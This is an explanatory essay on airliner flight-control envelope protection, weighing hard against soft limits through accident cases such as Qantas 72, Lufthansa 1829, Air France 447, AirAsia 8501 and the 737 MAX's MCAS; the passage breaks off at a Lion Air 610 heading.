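On the Hudson, the protection kept the captain from stalling but probably made the impact somewhat harder. Removing only the damping term near the surface might have given him a softer landing without risking a stall.

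The NTSB recommended better training on alpha protection and that manufacturers seeking certification show that pilots without exceptional skill can ditch the aircraft safely without engine power (reproduced in FAA, 2025). It did not ask Airbus to change the software. One likely reason is that the accident followed the loss of almost all thrust in both engines, whereas the Bilbao accident happened during an ordinary landing in gusts, which other crews would soon face. Training can teach pilots to keep their speed up, but a pilot who is already too slow and has the stick fully back cannot command any more nose-up pitch.

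## Hard limits acting on false data

At Habsheim, Warsaw, Bilbao and on the Hudson, the sensors were accurate, and the dispute was over how the computers used their readings. If the measured angle of attack is false, alpha protection, which normally limits what the pilot can command, can push the nose down on an aircraft that is nowhere near a stall, and the pilot cannot override it.

The main defence against false angle-of-attack data is to measure the angle three times. Airbus airliners have three angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on the fuselage that line up with the airflow, and each sends its reading through a separate air data unit. The flight control computers compare the three results and discard one that differs from the others. This defence failed in 2008, when the comparison did not reject false data from one unit, and in 2014, when two frozen sensors gave matching readings.

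### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an A330 with 303 passengers and 12 crew, was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth in clear, smooth air. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), one of the three air data units began sending brief false values, or spikes, for many quantities at once. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later and the captain took over. Stall and overspeed warnings kept sounding, and a stream of fault messages appeared, none of which indicated a problem with the flight controls.

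Two minutes after the fault began, the nose dropped abruptly to 8.4° below the horizon. The captain pulled back on the stick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. The load factor reached −0.8 g, which threw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling. The aircraft lost 690 feet before it returned to its previous altitude. Less than three minutes later it pitched down again, to 3.5°, and the stick again had no effect for at least two seconds.

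The accident injured at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers were sitting with their belts unfastened. The crew diverted to Learmonth, Western Australia, and landed 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

The unit's processor had been attaching the value of one quantity to the label of another. Investigators never established what triggered this. They judged most possible triggers unlikely, including software errors and transmissions from a nearby naval radio station, but could neither confirm nor rule out a high-energy particle striking a chip. The fault is known to have occurred only three times in 128 million hours of operation, twice in this unit.

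### How two spikes passed the filter

For most quantities, the A330's computers used the median of the three values. The median of 50.6°, 2.3° and 2.3° is 2.3°, so one extreme reading has no effect. Angle of attack was an exception because two of the three sensors sit close together on the right side of the fuselage. If the aircraft moves partly sideways through the air, both can be wrong by a similar amount, which makes the median wrong too.

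Airbus first used the A320's algorithm on the A330 and A340. On an A340 test flight in December 1991, both right-hand sensors temporarily gave wrong readings, and the computers rejected the left-hand sensor, which was correct. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm.

1. Twenty-five times a second, each computer compares the three angles. If one of them stays too far from the median for more than 1 second, the computer ignores that air data unit for the rest of the flight.
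2. To control the aircraft, the computer uses the average of sensors 1 and 2, one from each side, and limits how fast this average can change.
3. If sensor 1 or 2 moves too far from the median, the computer stops using the live readings and holds the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
4. When the 1.2 seconds are up, the computer takes the current average of sensors 1 and 2 once, without comparing it with sensor 3 and without limiting the change. It then returns to step 2.

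The weakness was in step 4. Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest the aircraft could rely on an old value while manoeuvring, so the computers then had to accept a new one, even if it was false. Airbus later simulated the first pitch-down and reproduced the recorded elevator movement by putting two spikes in the data from sensor 1.

| Seconds | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Angle the computers use | Result |
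|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) | First spike starts the 1.2-second hold |
| Before 1.0 | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) | Spike ends too soon for the computers to reject the unit |
| 1.2 | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° | Hold ends during a second spike; elevators start moving nose-down |
| 1.6 | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falling slowly from 26° | Second spike ends, but the nose-down command continues |
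| 3.0 | 2.3° | 2.3° | Below the trigger | Command ends and the captain's stick works again |

The computers limited how fast the average could change in order to smooth out errors, but here the limit prolonged the effect of an error. The false reading lasted 0.4 seconds after the hold ended, but the nose-down command lasted 1.8 seconds because the computers let the angle return to normal only gradually.

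The false angle triggered two functions at once. Alpha protection commanded 4° of nose-down elevator. Anti pitch-up compensation, which counters the tendency of a swept-wing aircraft to raise its nose at high speed and high angle of attack, added another 6°. The total of 10° was close to the most the computers could have commanded. A spike above about 58° would have had less effect, because it would have pushed the average above 30° and the computers would then have left normal law and dropped alpha protection.

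A different safeguard removed the protection. Each flight control computer has two channels that make the same calculation from data sampled at slightly different moments. The spikes caused the channels to disagree, and each disagreement made a computer lose some of its functions. By the end of the second pitch-down, no computer could still run normal law, and the aircraft switched to alternate law for the rest of the flight.

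### What Airbus had foreseen

In its safety assessment of the early 1990s, Airbus had listed a pitch-down "that cannot be counteracted by the crew" as a possible result of false angle-of-attack data. It classed this as hazardous, one step below catastrophic. Airbus found only one possible cause, two air data units being wrong at the same time, and calculated the probability as less than one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody had identified the danger of two spikes in the data 1.2 seconds apart.

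Flight 72 was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, a rate of about 3.6 per 100 million hours. The ATSB noted that this rate was within the range regulators accept for a hazardous event. But it was 36 times Airbus's own target, although a single event is a poor basis for estimating a rate.

The ATSB thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have destroyed an aircraft. Anti pitch-up compensation does not work at low speed or with the flaps out. Below 500 feet, alpha protection waits two seconds before acting, and the computers would have rejected a spike that lasted that long. In simulations just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even when the pilot did nothing.

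### Switching off the faulty unit

The crew could have prevented the first pitch-down only by switching off the air data part of the faulty unit. They received no message to do so, and the ATSB judged that nobody could reasonably have expected them to work it out in two minutes. After the accident, Airbus issued a procedure for the fault. When another Qantas A330 developed the same fault on 27 December 2008, its crew switched off the air data within 28 seconds and the aircraft did not pitch down. Crews could therefore follow the procedure quickly, but this aircraft might not have pitched down even without it, since the unit that later failed on Flight 72 had produced spikes for half an hour in September 2006 without affecting the flight path.

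A soft limit would probably have spared few of the injured. The pitch-down threw people to the ceiling within two seconds, and a pilot needs part of that time to notice the movement and pull. The captain reacted promptly and pulled by the right amount, but the ATSB noted that an excessive pull would have made the recovery more violent. A pilot fighting a heavy column might be more likely to pull too hard when the resistance suddenly disappears.

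Airbus redesigned the algorithm so that the same pattern of spikes could not cause another pitch-down, and the air data unit's manufacturer improved its fault detection. Airbus also checked how the computers processed other quantities and found lesser weaknesses, which mattered only if one of the three units was already unavailable. The ATSB suggested features that might have prevented the accident, such as comparing angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch.

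### Lufthansa 1829

The A320 family's algorithm had no 1.2-second hold, so it did not share the A330's flaw. It was vulnerable, however, to two sources of data being wrong at the same time, a failure that Airbus had considered less likely than one in a billion on the A330.

On 5 November 2014, Lufthansa Flight 1829, an A321 with 109 people aboard, took off from Bilbao in rain. About eight minutes later, as the aircraft climbed through 19,500 feet at −35°C, angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 froze in place at an angle of about 4.5°, according to Airbus's analysis in the German accident investigators' report (BFU, *Interim Report*, 2015). That angle was normal for the climb, so the frozen sensors had no effect at first.

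Alpha-prot, the protection's threshold, falls as Mach number rises. As the aircraft approached 31,000 feet, alpha-prot had fallen to 4.2°, below the frozen reading. The captain noticed that the band marking the protected speeds on his airspeed display was rising unusually fast. The co-pilot reduced the rate of climb and then disengaged the autopilot. With the autopilot on, the protection would have engaged only when the measured angle was 1° above alpha-prot. Disengaging it removed that margin, so the protection engaged immediately and the nose went down.

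Normally, lowering the nose reduces the measured angle of attack and the computers stop pushing it down, but a frozen vane cannot register the change. The aircraft also speeds up as it descends, which lowers alpha-prot further, so the frozen reading exceeds it by a wider margin. The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the nose sank to 3.5° below the horizon and the descent rate reached 4,000 feet per minute.

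The captain took over and pulled the stick fully back, which stopped the descent. About a minute and a half after the autopilot disengaged, the aircraft was level at 27,000 feet, but he had to hold the stick about two-thirds of the way back to keep it there. At a higher speed, he would have had to pull it back further.

The third sensor was working, but its reading did not affect the nose-down command. As long as the computers accepted air data units 1 and 2, they used only those two to control the aircraft. A minute after the autopilot disengaged, the computers rejected unit 3 because it disagreed with the other two.

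The crew found no procedure for the situation and exchanged messages with Lufthansa's technicians. At the technicians' suggestion, they first switched off unit 3, which had the correct data, but this changed nothing and they switched it back on. The technicians then realised from the recorded angles that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen, and suggested that switching off unit 2 might be enough. The crew did this 55 minutes after the dive began. The flight control computers had already rejected unit 3, so this left them with only one unit and they changed to alternate law, which ended the nose-down command. The captain could release the stick, and the autopilot worked again.

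### When the wrong sensors agree

A comparison of three sensors can identify the one that is wrong only if the other two are right. When two sensors are wrong by the same amount, the median is also wrong, and the correct sensor appears faulty. The 1991 redesign of the A330's algorithm was meant to address this problem for sensors on the same side of the aircraft. The algorithm would not have helped on Flight 1829, because it would have used the average of the two frozen sensors. Airbus issued a similar warning for the A330 and A340.

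Two sensors are much more likely to fail together if their failures share a cause. If each vane sticks once in 100,000 flight hours and the failures are independent, the chance of any two of the three sticking in the same hour is about 3 in 10 billion. If one in every hundred of these failures also makes a second vane stick, the chance is at least 1 in 10 million, more than 300 times as high. These rates are illustrative, but shared causes do occur. In 2008, water left from rinsing an A320 froze inside two of its sensors near Perpignan, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. All three Lufthansa sensors had climbed through the same rain into the same cold air. The manufacturer examined them with the BFU present and found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain a blockage.

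A fourth vane of the same kind would offer limited protection against such a cause, and a different kind of measurement would help more. In steady flight without strong vertical winds, angle of attack is roughly the difference between where the nose points and the path the aircraft follows, and the inertial sensors can supply both. A check for unchanging values might also have worked, since the measured angle on Flight 1829 stayed constant for about an hour and a half. Comparing three sensors is still much better than relying on one, as MCAS, an automatic trim function on the Boeing 737 MAX, did. Reactor protection systems also vote among several channels, and shared causes can defeat them in the same way.

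On 8 December 2014, Airbus sent operators of the A320 family a warning and a temporary procedure. According to the warning, as quoted in the forum thread *OEB Alpha Prot*, in the worst case the nose-down movement "cannot be stopped with backward sidestick inputs, even in the full backward position". This would be more serious than the failure on Flight 1829, where full back stick worked. The FAA's 1988 conditions for the A320 were meant to rule out this kind of sensor failure.

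The next day, EASA issued an emergency directive that made the procedure compulsory and required airlines to inform crews before their next flight. According to the BFU, crews were to disable alpha protection by switching off two of the three air data units. They did not have to work out which sensors were wrong, as the Lufthansa crew had tried to do when it first switched off the unit with correct data. However, the procedure also removes genuine stall protection, and the stall warning that replaces it still depends on angle-of-attack data.

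Flight 1829 is a stronger case than Flight 72 for letting pilots override a limit. The false command lasted almost an hour, so the crew had plenty of time to recognise that the aircraft was flying normally apart from the constant push. With a soft limit, they could have kept pulling past it even if the aircraft had accelerated, although the extra force might have tired them. A single switch to disable the protection would have helped even more, provided they knew when to use it.

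### JetBlue 1230

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, suddenly pitched down while cruising at 35,000 feet. The NTSB described smooth air and clear weather (Adam Report, *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025, over the Gulf*, 2026). According to the NTSB's preliminary report, cited in JustHelicopters' *Passengers sue Airbus after sudden altitude drop on JetBlue flight*, the aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants were injured. All the injuries were minor. The crew diverted to Tampa.

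The evidence so far points to a fault in a flight control computer rather than a protection function acting on false data. The A320 has two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), and either can control the elevators. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* quotes a report to the FAA in which JetBlue said it had examined the flight data, identified the second ELAC as the cause, and replaced it. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, which gives preliminary information from the American authorities, says that the pitch-down lasted four or five seconds and probably occurred as control switched from one ELAC to the other.

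The autopilot also stayed on and corrected the movement. On the A320 family, the autopilot disengages when alpha protection takes over, so alpha protection was probably not involved. EASA was more cautious than JetBlue about the cause, calling the ELAC malfunction a "possible contributing factor" in a passage quoted in AVweb's *EASA Issues Emergency Directive On A320 Aircraft*.

On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls, based on its analysis of a recent event. EASA (2025) issued an emergency directive the same day. It identified the affected computer as the ELAC B with the L104 standard and required airlines to change to the acceptable standard, L103+, before further flights. About 6,000 aircraft were affected, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025).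 The FAA issued a matching order that day (FAA, 2026).

Regulators were concerned that the corrupted data could cause something worse than what happened to Flight 1230. AirlineGeeks' *A320 Fleet Hit With Emergency Flight-Control Directive* (2025) reports that it could cause uncommanded elevator movements large enough to exceed the aircraft's structural limits. Envelope protection might not prevent this, because the fault could corrupt the computers' calculation or their signal to the elevators.

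Passengers suing Airbus and JetBlue dispute the radiation explanation. According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, their lawyers point out that the French investigators mentioned the switch between ELACs but not radiation. They also allege that JetBlue already knew of a fleet-wide problem in which such a switch caused sudden changes of pitch. No court or investigator is reported to have confirmed these claims. Both explanations could be true, since corrupted data might have caused the fault that led to the switch. But if switching alone can move the elevators, protecting the computers against radiation would not fully solve the problem.

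The incident is weak evidence for choosing between hard and soft limits. The pilots were not trying to exceed a limit, and the autopilot corrected the movement within seconds. A 777 also relies on computers to move its elevators, and a similar fault could injure people before the crew could reach the switch that disconnects the computers. Flight 1829 lost nearly 4,000 feet and no one was injured, while Flight 1230 lost about 100 feet and 22 people were injured. Pilots can use their authority to stop a false command that persists, but they can do little about an abrupt one that ends within seconds.

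## Stalls after the protection was lost

A pilot can fly Airbus fly-by-wire aircraft for years without feeling one approach a stall, because in normal law the computers prevent it from stalling. Critics of hard limits argue that this leaves crews unprepared for the rare flight on which the protection is lost. The crew then has to judge how close the aircraft is to a stall, at short notice and usually while dealing with other faults.

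Air France Flight 447 is the best-known accident of this kind. Two A320s also stalled after losing the same protection, one near Perpignan in November 2008 and one off Indonesia in December 2014. Comparing the three accidents helps separate dependence on the protection from other possible causes.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain had left the cockpit to two co-pilots. The one flying was 32 and had 807 hours on the A330, while his colleague had 4,479.

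BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) traces the accident to a brief loss of airspeed data, probably caused by ice crystals in the Pitot probes. These are forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air, from which the computers work out speed. Crystals can collect inside a probe faster than its heater clears them. The measured pressure then drops and the indicated speed falls sharply. In the BEA's example, an A330 flying at 272 knots would indicate 97 knots, and its indicated altitude would fall by about 300 feet although the aircraft had not descended. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

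The A330 has three probes, and its flight control computers normally use the median speed, which can be wrong if ice blocks several probes at once. So if the speed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in a second, the computers switch to a form of alternate law that has no angle-of-attack limit and in which the stick moves the ailerons directly.

At 2:10:05 UTC the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust. The speed shown on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the aircraft changed to alternate law. The pilot flying took over and moved the stick almost from stop to stop to control a roll. He also pulled back, raising the nose to 11° within ten seconds. He may have been trying to regain the 300 feet that the altimeter falsely showed as lost, but this is a guess. The other pilot said they had lost the speed readings, mentioned alternate law, and told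 him several times to descend. He lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing.

| Time | Altitude | Angle of attack | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 35,000 ft | About 2.5° | Autopilot disconnects |
| 2:10:49 | Above 37,000 ft | Just under 5° | Nose is down to about 6° and the roll is under control |
| 2:10:51 | Above 37,000 ft | About 6° | Continuous stall warning starts; pilot sets full thrust and pulls back |
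| About 2:11:10 | 38,000 ft | 16° | Highest point; pilot is still pulling back |
| About 2:11:45 | 35,000 ft | Over 40° | Stall warning stops; aircraft is falling at 10,000 ft per minute |
| About 2:12:17 | Under 30,000 ft | Falling, but above 35° | Pilot pushes forward; stall warning returns |
| 2:13:32 | About 10,000 ft | Above 35° | Both pilots move their sticks about 15 seconds later |
| 2:14:28 | Sea level | About 60° | Impact |

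The first and last angles, and the altitude at 2:12:17, are estimates from other recorded values. At the end, the nose was 16.2° above the horizon. The aircraft was descending at about 108 knots and moving forward at 107 knots, so its path pointed about 45° down. Ignoring wind, the angle of attack was the sum of those two angles, about 61°.

The left-hand speed display was correct again 15 seconds before the continuous stall warning began, and all three displayed speeds agreed about 15 seconds after. The engines worked normally throughout. The BEA found that the pilot's inputs had destabilised the flight path and that the crew did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it. They did not recognise the approach to the stall and never diagnosed the stall.

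### A warning that rewarded the wrong input

The stall warning on the A330 depends on the angle-of-attack vanes, which need enough airflow to line up properly. When all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the vane readings as invalid and the warning cannot sound. This rule prevents false warnings, but it also silences the warning in a deep enough stall.

Flight 447 reached that condition seconds after the captain came back to the cockpit. About half a minute later, the pilot flying correctly pushed the stick forward. The angle of attack decreased, the measured speeds became valid, and the stall warning started again because the wing was still far beyond the stall. To the pilots, lowering the nose appeared to set off the warning, and they had no angle-of-attack display to show that the wing was already stalled.

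This reversal helps explain why the crew did not recover, but not how the aircraft stalled, since the warning had by then sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

During the minute after the continuous warning began, the automatic trim also moved the tailplane from 3° to 13° nose-up, where it stayed. In normal law the trim stops when alpha protection engages, but in alternate law it kept following the pilot's pull. Losing the protection therefore also removed a limit on how far the aircraft could trim itself into the stall.

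### Perpignan

At Perpignan the crew deliberately slowed the aircraft to check that the protection worked. XL Airways Germany was about to return the leased A320 to its owner, and the lease required a series of in-flight checks. Seven people were aboard. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 stuck in level flight at 32,000 feet and stayed stuck for the rest of the flight. Unaware of this, the crew began the low-speed check about an hour into the flight, as they returned towards Perpignan.

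The summary *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* explains that the crew kept reducing speed when the protection did not act where they would have expected it to. It could not act because two of the three sensors were blocked. The aircraft stalled and fell into the sea, killing everyone aboard.

At Perpignan, two sensors had frozen at a cruising angle of attack, well below the threshold for slow flight, so the real angle could rise to the stall while the computers still registered a cruising one. On Lufthansa Flight 1829, by contrast, two frozen sensors triggered the protection needlessly.

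The Perpignan crew depended on the protection more directly than the crew of Flight 447 did, because they were checking a hard limit by flying up to it. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that they did this at a relatively low altitude and lacked training and experience in such flights. They would have depended less on the protection if they had started higher and abandoned the check at a minimum speed calculated beforehand.

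### AirAsia 8501

On 28 December 2014 an Indonesia AirAsia A320 crashed in the Karimata Strait, killing all 162 people aboard. According to DW's *AirAsia final report blames crew, computer fault* (2015), a cracked solder joint had been causing faults in the unit that limits how far the rudder can move. The fault had occurred 23 times in the previous year, becoming more frequent in the last three months.

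The captain had seen the same fault three days earlier. On the accident flight, according to Flying's *AirAsia QZ8501 Crash*, one of the pilots tried to clear it by pulling a circuit breaker, which the procedures did not recommend. Both flight augmentation computers then failed, and the aircraft lost its autopilot, automatic thrust and normal law. The crew had therefore disabled the protection, apparently without intending to.

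AeroInside reports that the rudder moved 2° to the left and the aircraft rolled to a 54° bank. Nine seconds passed before either pilot made an input. According to AVweb's *Air Asia Report*, the captain then told the first officer, who was flying, to "pull down", and the first officer pulled back. The aircraft climbed steeply and stalled. The investigators found that the captain never properly took over and that the two pilots' conflicting stick inputs made recovery ineffective. The stall warning stayed on until the recording ended, according to the accident report, as quoted by Aviation Today (2015).

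### How far dependence explains the stalls

In all three accidents, the crew stalled an aircraft whose hard limit would normally have prevented a stall. A sensor failure removed the limit on Flight 447, and an improvised reset removed it on Flight 8501. At Perpignan, the aircraft was still in normal law as it slowed, so the crew had no mode change to notice.

The pilot's inputs on Flight 447 suggest he was flying as though he still had stall protection. When the continuous stall warning began, he set full thrust and pulled back, which is close to what Airbus teaches for escaping terrain in normal law. His colleague had mentioned alternate law half a minute earlier, but a pilot can hear that without realizing how it changes the aircraft's response to the stick.

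Fear of flying too fast could also make a pilot pull up. The BEA observes that pilots learn to regard overspeed as a serious danger, although modern wings and fly-by-wire have made it much less dangerous. It adds that training does not show pilots what happens well beyond the speed limit. Such a fear fits the crew's moving the thrust levers to idle after the aircraft had stalled, but not their earlier decision to set full thrust.

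There is firmer evidence that pilots rely on protection. The pilot of Asiana 214 was counting on automatic thrust, and the captain at Habsheim may have been counting on alpha protection. The objection to hard limits is that relying on them also erodes a pilot's ability to fly without them. These cases do not show whether it does, because the pilots thought they still had the protection.

Dependence on the protection may have contributed to the stall of Flight 447, but it is very unlikely to have caused it alone. Other Air France crews had repeatedly met Pitot icing at high altitude in 2008 and 2009, and none of those flights crashed. Pilots also lose control of aircraft without such protection, as happened when China Airlines 006, a conventional 747, went into a dive.

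Soft limits might not have helped, because a 777 that loses all its air data also loses its envelope protection. Another remedy would be to keep a hard limit for longer. The vanes on Flight 447 still worked well enough to trigger the stall warning, so the computers had usable angle-of-attack data when they dropped the limit. But the safe angle depends on Mach number, which the computers had briefly lost. They could perhaps have restored the limit when the airspeeds recovered, at the risk of relying on a system that had just supplied false data. A designer might hesitate to take that risk because, on Qantas 72, false angle-of-attack data caused the computers to pitch the aircraft down.

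### Stall training

The only stall exercises on record for Flight 447's two co-pilots were in their original A320 courses, in 1998 and 2004. Their later A330 courses covered only the differences between the two aircraft types.

The difference in stall warnings mattered. The A320 often uses a threshold chosen for low altitude, while the A330's threshold falls as Mach number rises. In cruise at Mach 0.8, the A330's warning starts only about 1.5° above the normal angle of attack. An extra degree of angle of attack corresponds to a loss of about 5 knots near the ground, but about 25 in cruise. Exercises flown at low altitude would have given a pilot little feel for how easily he could use up the margin at 35,000 feet.

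All three pilots had practised handling unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–09 training season, and the pilot flying did so in February, four months before the accident. But an exercise in which the pilot expects the failure may not prepare him to recognise it when it happens without warning at night.

Flight 8501 shows that training is not a complete answer. A summary of the accident on the Radschool website says that the captain's conversion to the A320 had included simulator practice in stall recovery in alternate law. But he was not flying when the upset began and never took clear control, so his training had little chance to help.

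### Displays and sidesticks

The A330's stall warning was intermittent on Flight 447, but the warning on Flight 8501 never stopped and that crew did not recover either. An uninterrupted warning would have given the pilots of Flight 447 better information in the last three minutes, though they might still not have recovered.

The missing airspeeds on Flight 447 affected several displays. The flight directors' crossbars disappear when the computers reject too much of the data. When the data recover, the bars return automatically in a mode that holds a vertical speed. The crew did not switch the flight directors off, so if the bars returned during the climb, they could have guided the pilot to continue it. The marker on the speed scale that shows where the stall warning begins also disappears when the flight control computers reject the air data.

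Flight 8501 is the strongest case against unlinked sidesticks. The computers add the two pilots' inputs, so a full push by one and a full pull by the other cancel out. With linked columns, each pilot would have felt the other's effort.

On Flight 447, the two pilots moved their sticks simultaneously only late in the aircraft's fall. The pilot who was not flying took priority over the other stick about three minutes before impact, but his colleague took it back almost at once without saying so. Linked controls might have made that exchange obvious. They would also have let the captain see the column being held back when he returned. But the pilot who was not flying had already seen the climb on his instruments and asked for a descent, so his difficulty was getting his colleague to act. Whether to link the sticks is also a separate design choice from whether to impose hard limits.

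### The Paris ruling

French courts disagreed about who was to blame for Flight 447. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, an appeal court sent it to trial in 2021, and the trial court acquitted Airbus and Air France in April 2023. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), the trial court found that the companies had made imprudent errors but that these had no indisputable causal link to the accident.

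On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). The court held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to an AFP report published by ETV Bharat, *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026).

The court set out its reasons in *Les fautes retenues (2026)*. It faulted Airbus for four things:

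- The cockpit displays gave no general message explaining the source of the failure in its first seconds.
- Airbus had not introduced its stall recovery procedure before the accident.
- It had classed the loss of airspeed as "major" instead of "hazardous", a rating that would have allowed regulators to ground the aircraft.
- It had been slow to warn airlines.

Air France's faults were inadequate training and too little use of its crews' reports of icing. None of the listed faults concerns the use of hard limits, the change to alternate law or the unlinked sidesticks.

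The court went further than the BEA, whose investigations do not assign blame. It held that a clearer message and the new procedure would have allowed the crew to react properly. Experts had told the court that the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet, which supports the claim that a correct response could have worked. It is much harder to establish whether this crew, which had ignored almost a minute of stall warning, would have responded correctly.

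In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus announced an appeal on the legal questions to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases. Air France also said it would appeal, according to Claims Journal, so neither conviction was final when announced.

### Changes since the accidents

The BEA made 41 safety recommendations after Flight 447, on subjects including pilot training, simulators and cockpit design. Flying reports that they called for better simulators and more realistic exercises. Air France changed its crew training and its aircraft equipment. After Flight 8501, according to AVweb, the investigators recommended mandatory training in recovering from upsets and firmer procedures for taking over the controls.

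Airbus's recent additions to alternate law include protections that survive a double failure of the flight augmentation computers, such as the one on Flight 8501, and a pitch limit that addresses the long nose-up inputs on Flight 447. Neither would necessarily have helped at Perpignan, where the computers relied on two frozen sensors.

On 6 July 2026, a British Airways A320, Flight 919 from Düsseldorf, had an air data failure while approaching Heathrow. According to the UK investigators' preliminary notification, published by BEA as *Serious incident to an Airbus A320 operated by British Airways on 06/07/26*, the crew received a stall warning and flew the aircraft in alternate law. A second warning followed at 3,000 feet, with a "possible aggressive recovery", and the aircraft landed safely. IBTimes UK's *British Airways Jet Issues Emergency Mayday Over London After Mid-Air Stall Warnings*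 reports that it descended to about 2,200 feet during the recovery. The investigators have not said that the aircraft stalled or that either pilot made a mistake. The investigation is still open and will have to explain, among other things, why the aircraft lost normal law, which Airbus says survives any single failure.

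## The 737 MAX and MCAS

Boeing gave 777 pilots final authority over the flight controls. But on the 737 MAX, an older short-haul jet updated with new engines, it added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), an automatic function that pushed the nose down while the pilot was pulling it up. Pilots could override MCAS with a switch on the control wheel or disable it with a pair of switches behind the thrust levers. Two crews were still unable to counter it, and their aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing all 346 people on board.

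### What MCAS was for

The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) describes MCAS as part of the speed trim system, which improves the aircraft's handling in pitch at certain speeds and angles of attack. The MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and sit further forward. At a high angle of attack they produce some lift ahead of the wing, which makes the control column feel lighter as the aircraft nears a stall. A pilot should have to pull harder at that point. MCAS restored the heavier feel by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

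MCAS operated only when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, it activated when the angle of attack passed a threshold that depended on Mach number. The 737 has two angle-of-attack sensors and two flight control computers, but only one computer ran MCAS on any given flight. That computer used only the sensor on its own side, so one false reading was enough to activate MCAS.

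Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the load factor were high, and it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6°. During flight testing, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. The company removed the load factor condition and raised the maximum movement to 2.5°, about four times the original limit.

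MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27° per second, so a full command took about nine seconds. The cockpit indicator shows the stabiliser's position in one-degree units, from 0 at the nose-down stop to about 17. A stabiliser at 4.6 units would reach the stop during a second full command if nobody moved it back.

### Why pulling back did not stop it

On earlier 737s, pulling the column back interrupts any electrical signal that would trim the nose down. This column cutout makes sense because a pilot who is pulling up presumably doesn't want the trim to push the other way. But a pilot approaching a stall is also pulling back, and MCAS had to work then. Boeing therefore modified the cutout so that pulling back, the pilot's most natural response, did not interrupt nose-down trim while MCAS was active.

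The pilot could still resist with the elevators, the hinged panels at the back of the stabiliser. But the further the stabiliser moved, the harder he had to pull to hold the nose up.

The trim switches on the control wheel stopped MCAS and could reverse its trim inputs. But using them also reset the function, so MCAS began a new command if the measured angle of attack was still too high five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming. KNKT explains that Boeing had assumed pilots would trim until the aircraft was completely back in balance. If a pilot stopped early, the next command began with the nose already partly trimmed down.

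The pilot's trim switches also moved the stabiliser more slowly than MCAS did. With the flaps up, the 737's electric trim normally runs at its lower rate, but MCAS used the higher rate meant for flight with the flaps down. At one point on the Lion Air flight, eight seconds of pilot trim moved the stabiliser 1.6 units, or 0.2 units per second. Undoing a full MCAS command at that rate takes over 12 seconds.

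Suppose the stabiliser starts at 4.6 units and the pilot answers each full MCAS command with five seconds of opposite trim, which restores one unit. The stabiliser goes to 2.1, back to 3.1, down to 0.6 and up to 1.6. It hits the stop during the third command, about 45 seconds after the first began.

The cut-out switches ended this cycle by removing power from the trim motor. This also disabled electric trim, so the pilots could only wind the stabiliser back by hand, using the wheel beside each seat.

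### The flight before Lion Air 610

The Lion Air 737 MAX had been in service for less than three months when the captain's speed and altitude displays began to fail intermittently. On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor. AviTrader reports that a repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated the replacement, which read about 21° too high. The engineer did not record the readings from the installation test. KNKT found that the photographs he supplied of the test showed a different aircraft.

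On the flight to Jakarta that evening, MCAS repeatedly trimmed the nose down. The captain stopped it with the cut-out switches. The movement returned when he restored the power, so he switched it off again, and the crew used the trim wheel for the rest of the flight. They recognised that the stabiliser was moving when it should not, but they did not know that MCAS existed, because neither the flight manual nor their training mentioned it.

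In the technical log, the crew reported disagreements in airspeed and altitude and a warning light for the column's artificial feel, but did not mention the automatic trim or the cut-out switches. Engineers in Jakarta flushed an air-pressure line, cleaned an electrical connector and released the aircraft with the faulty sensor still fitted. The next crew therefore did not know how the earlier crew had diagnosed and remedied the problem.

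### Lion Air 610

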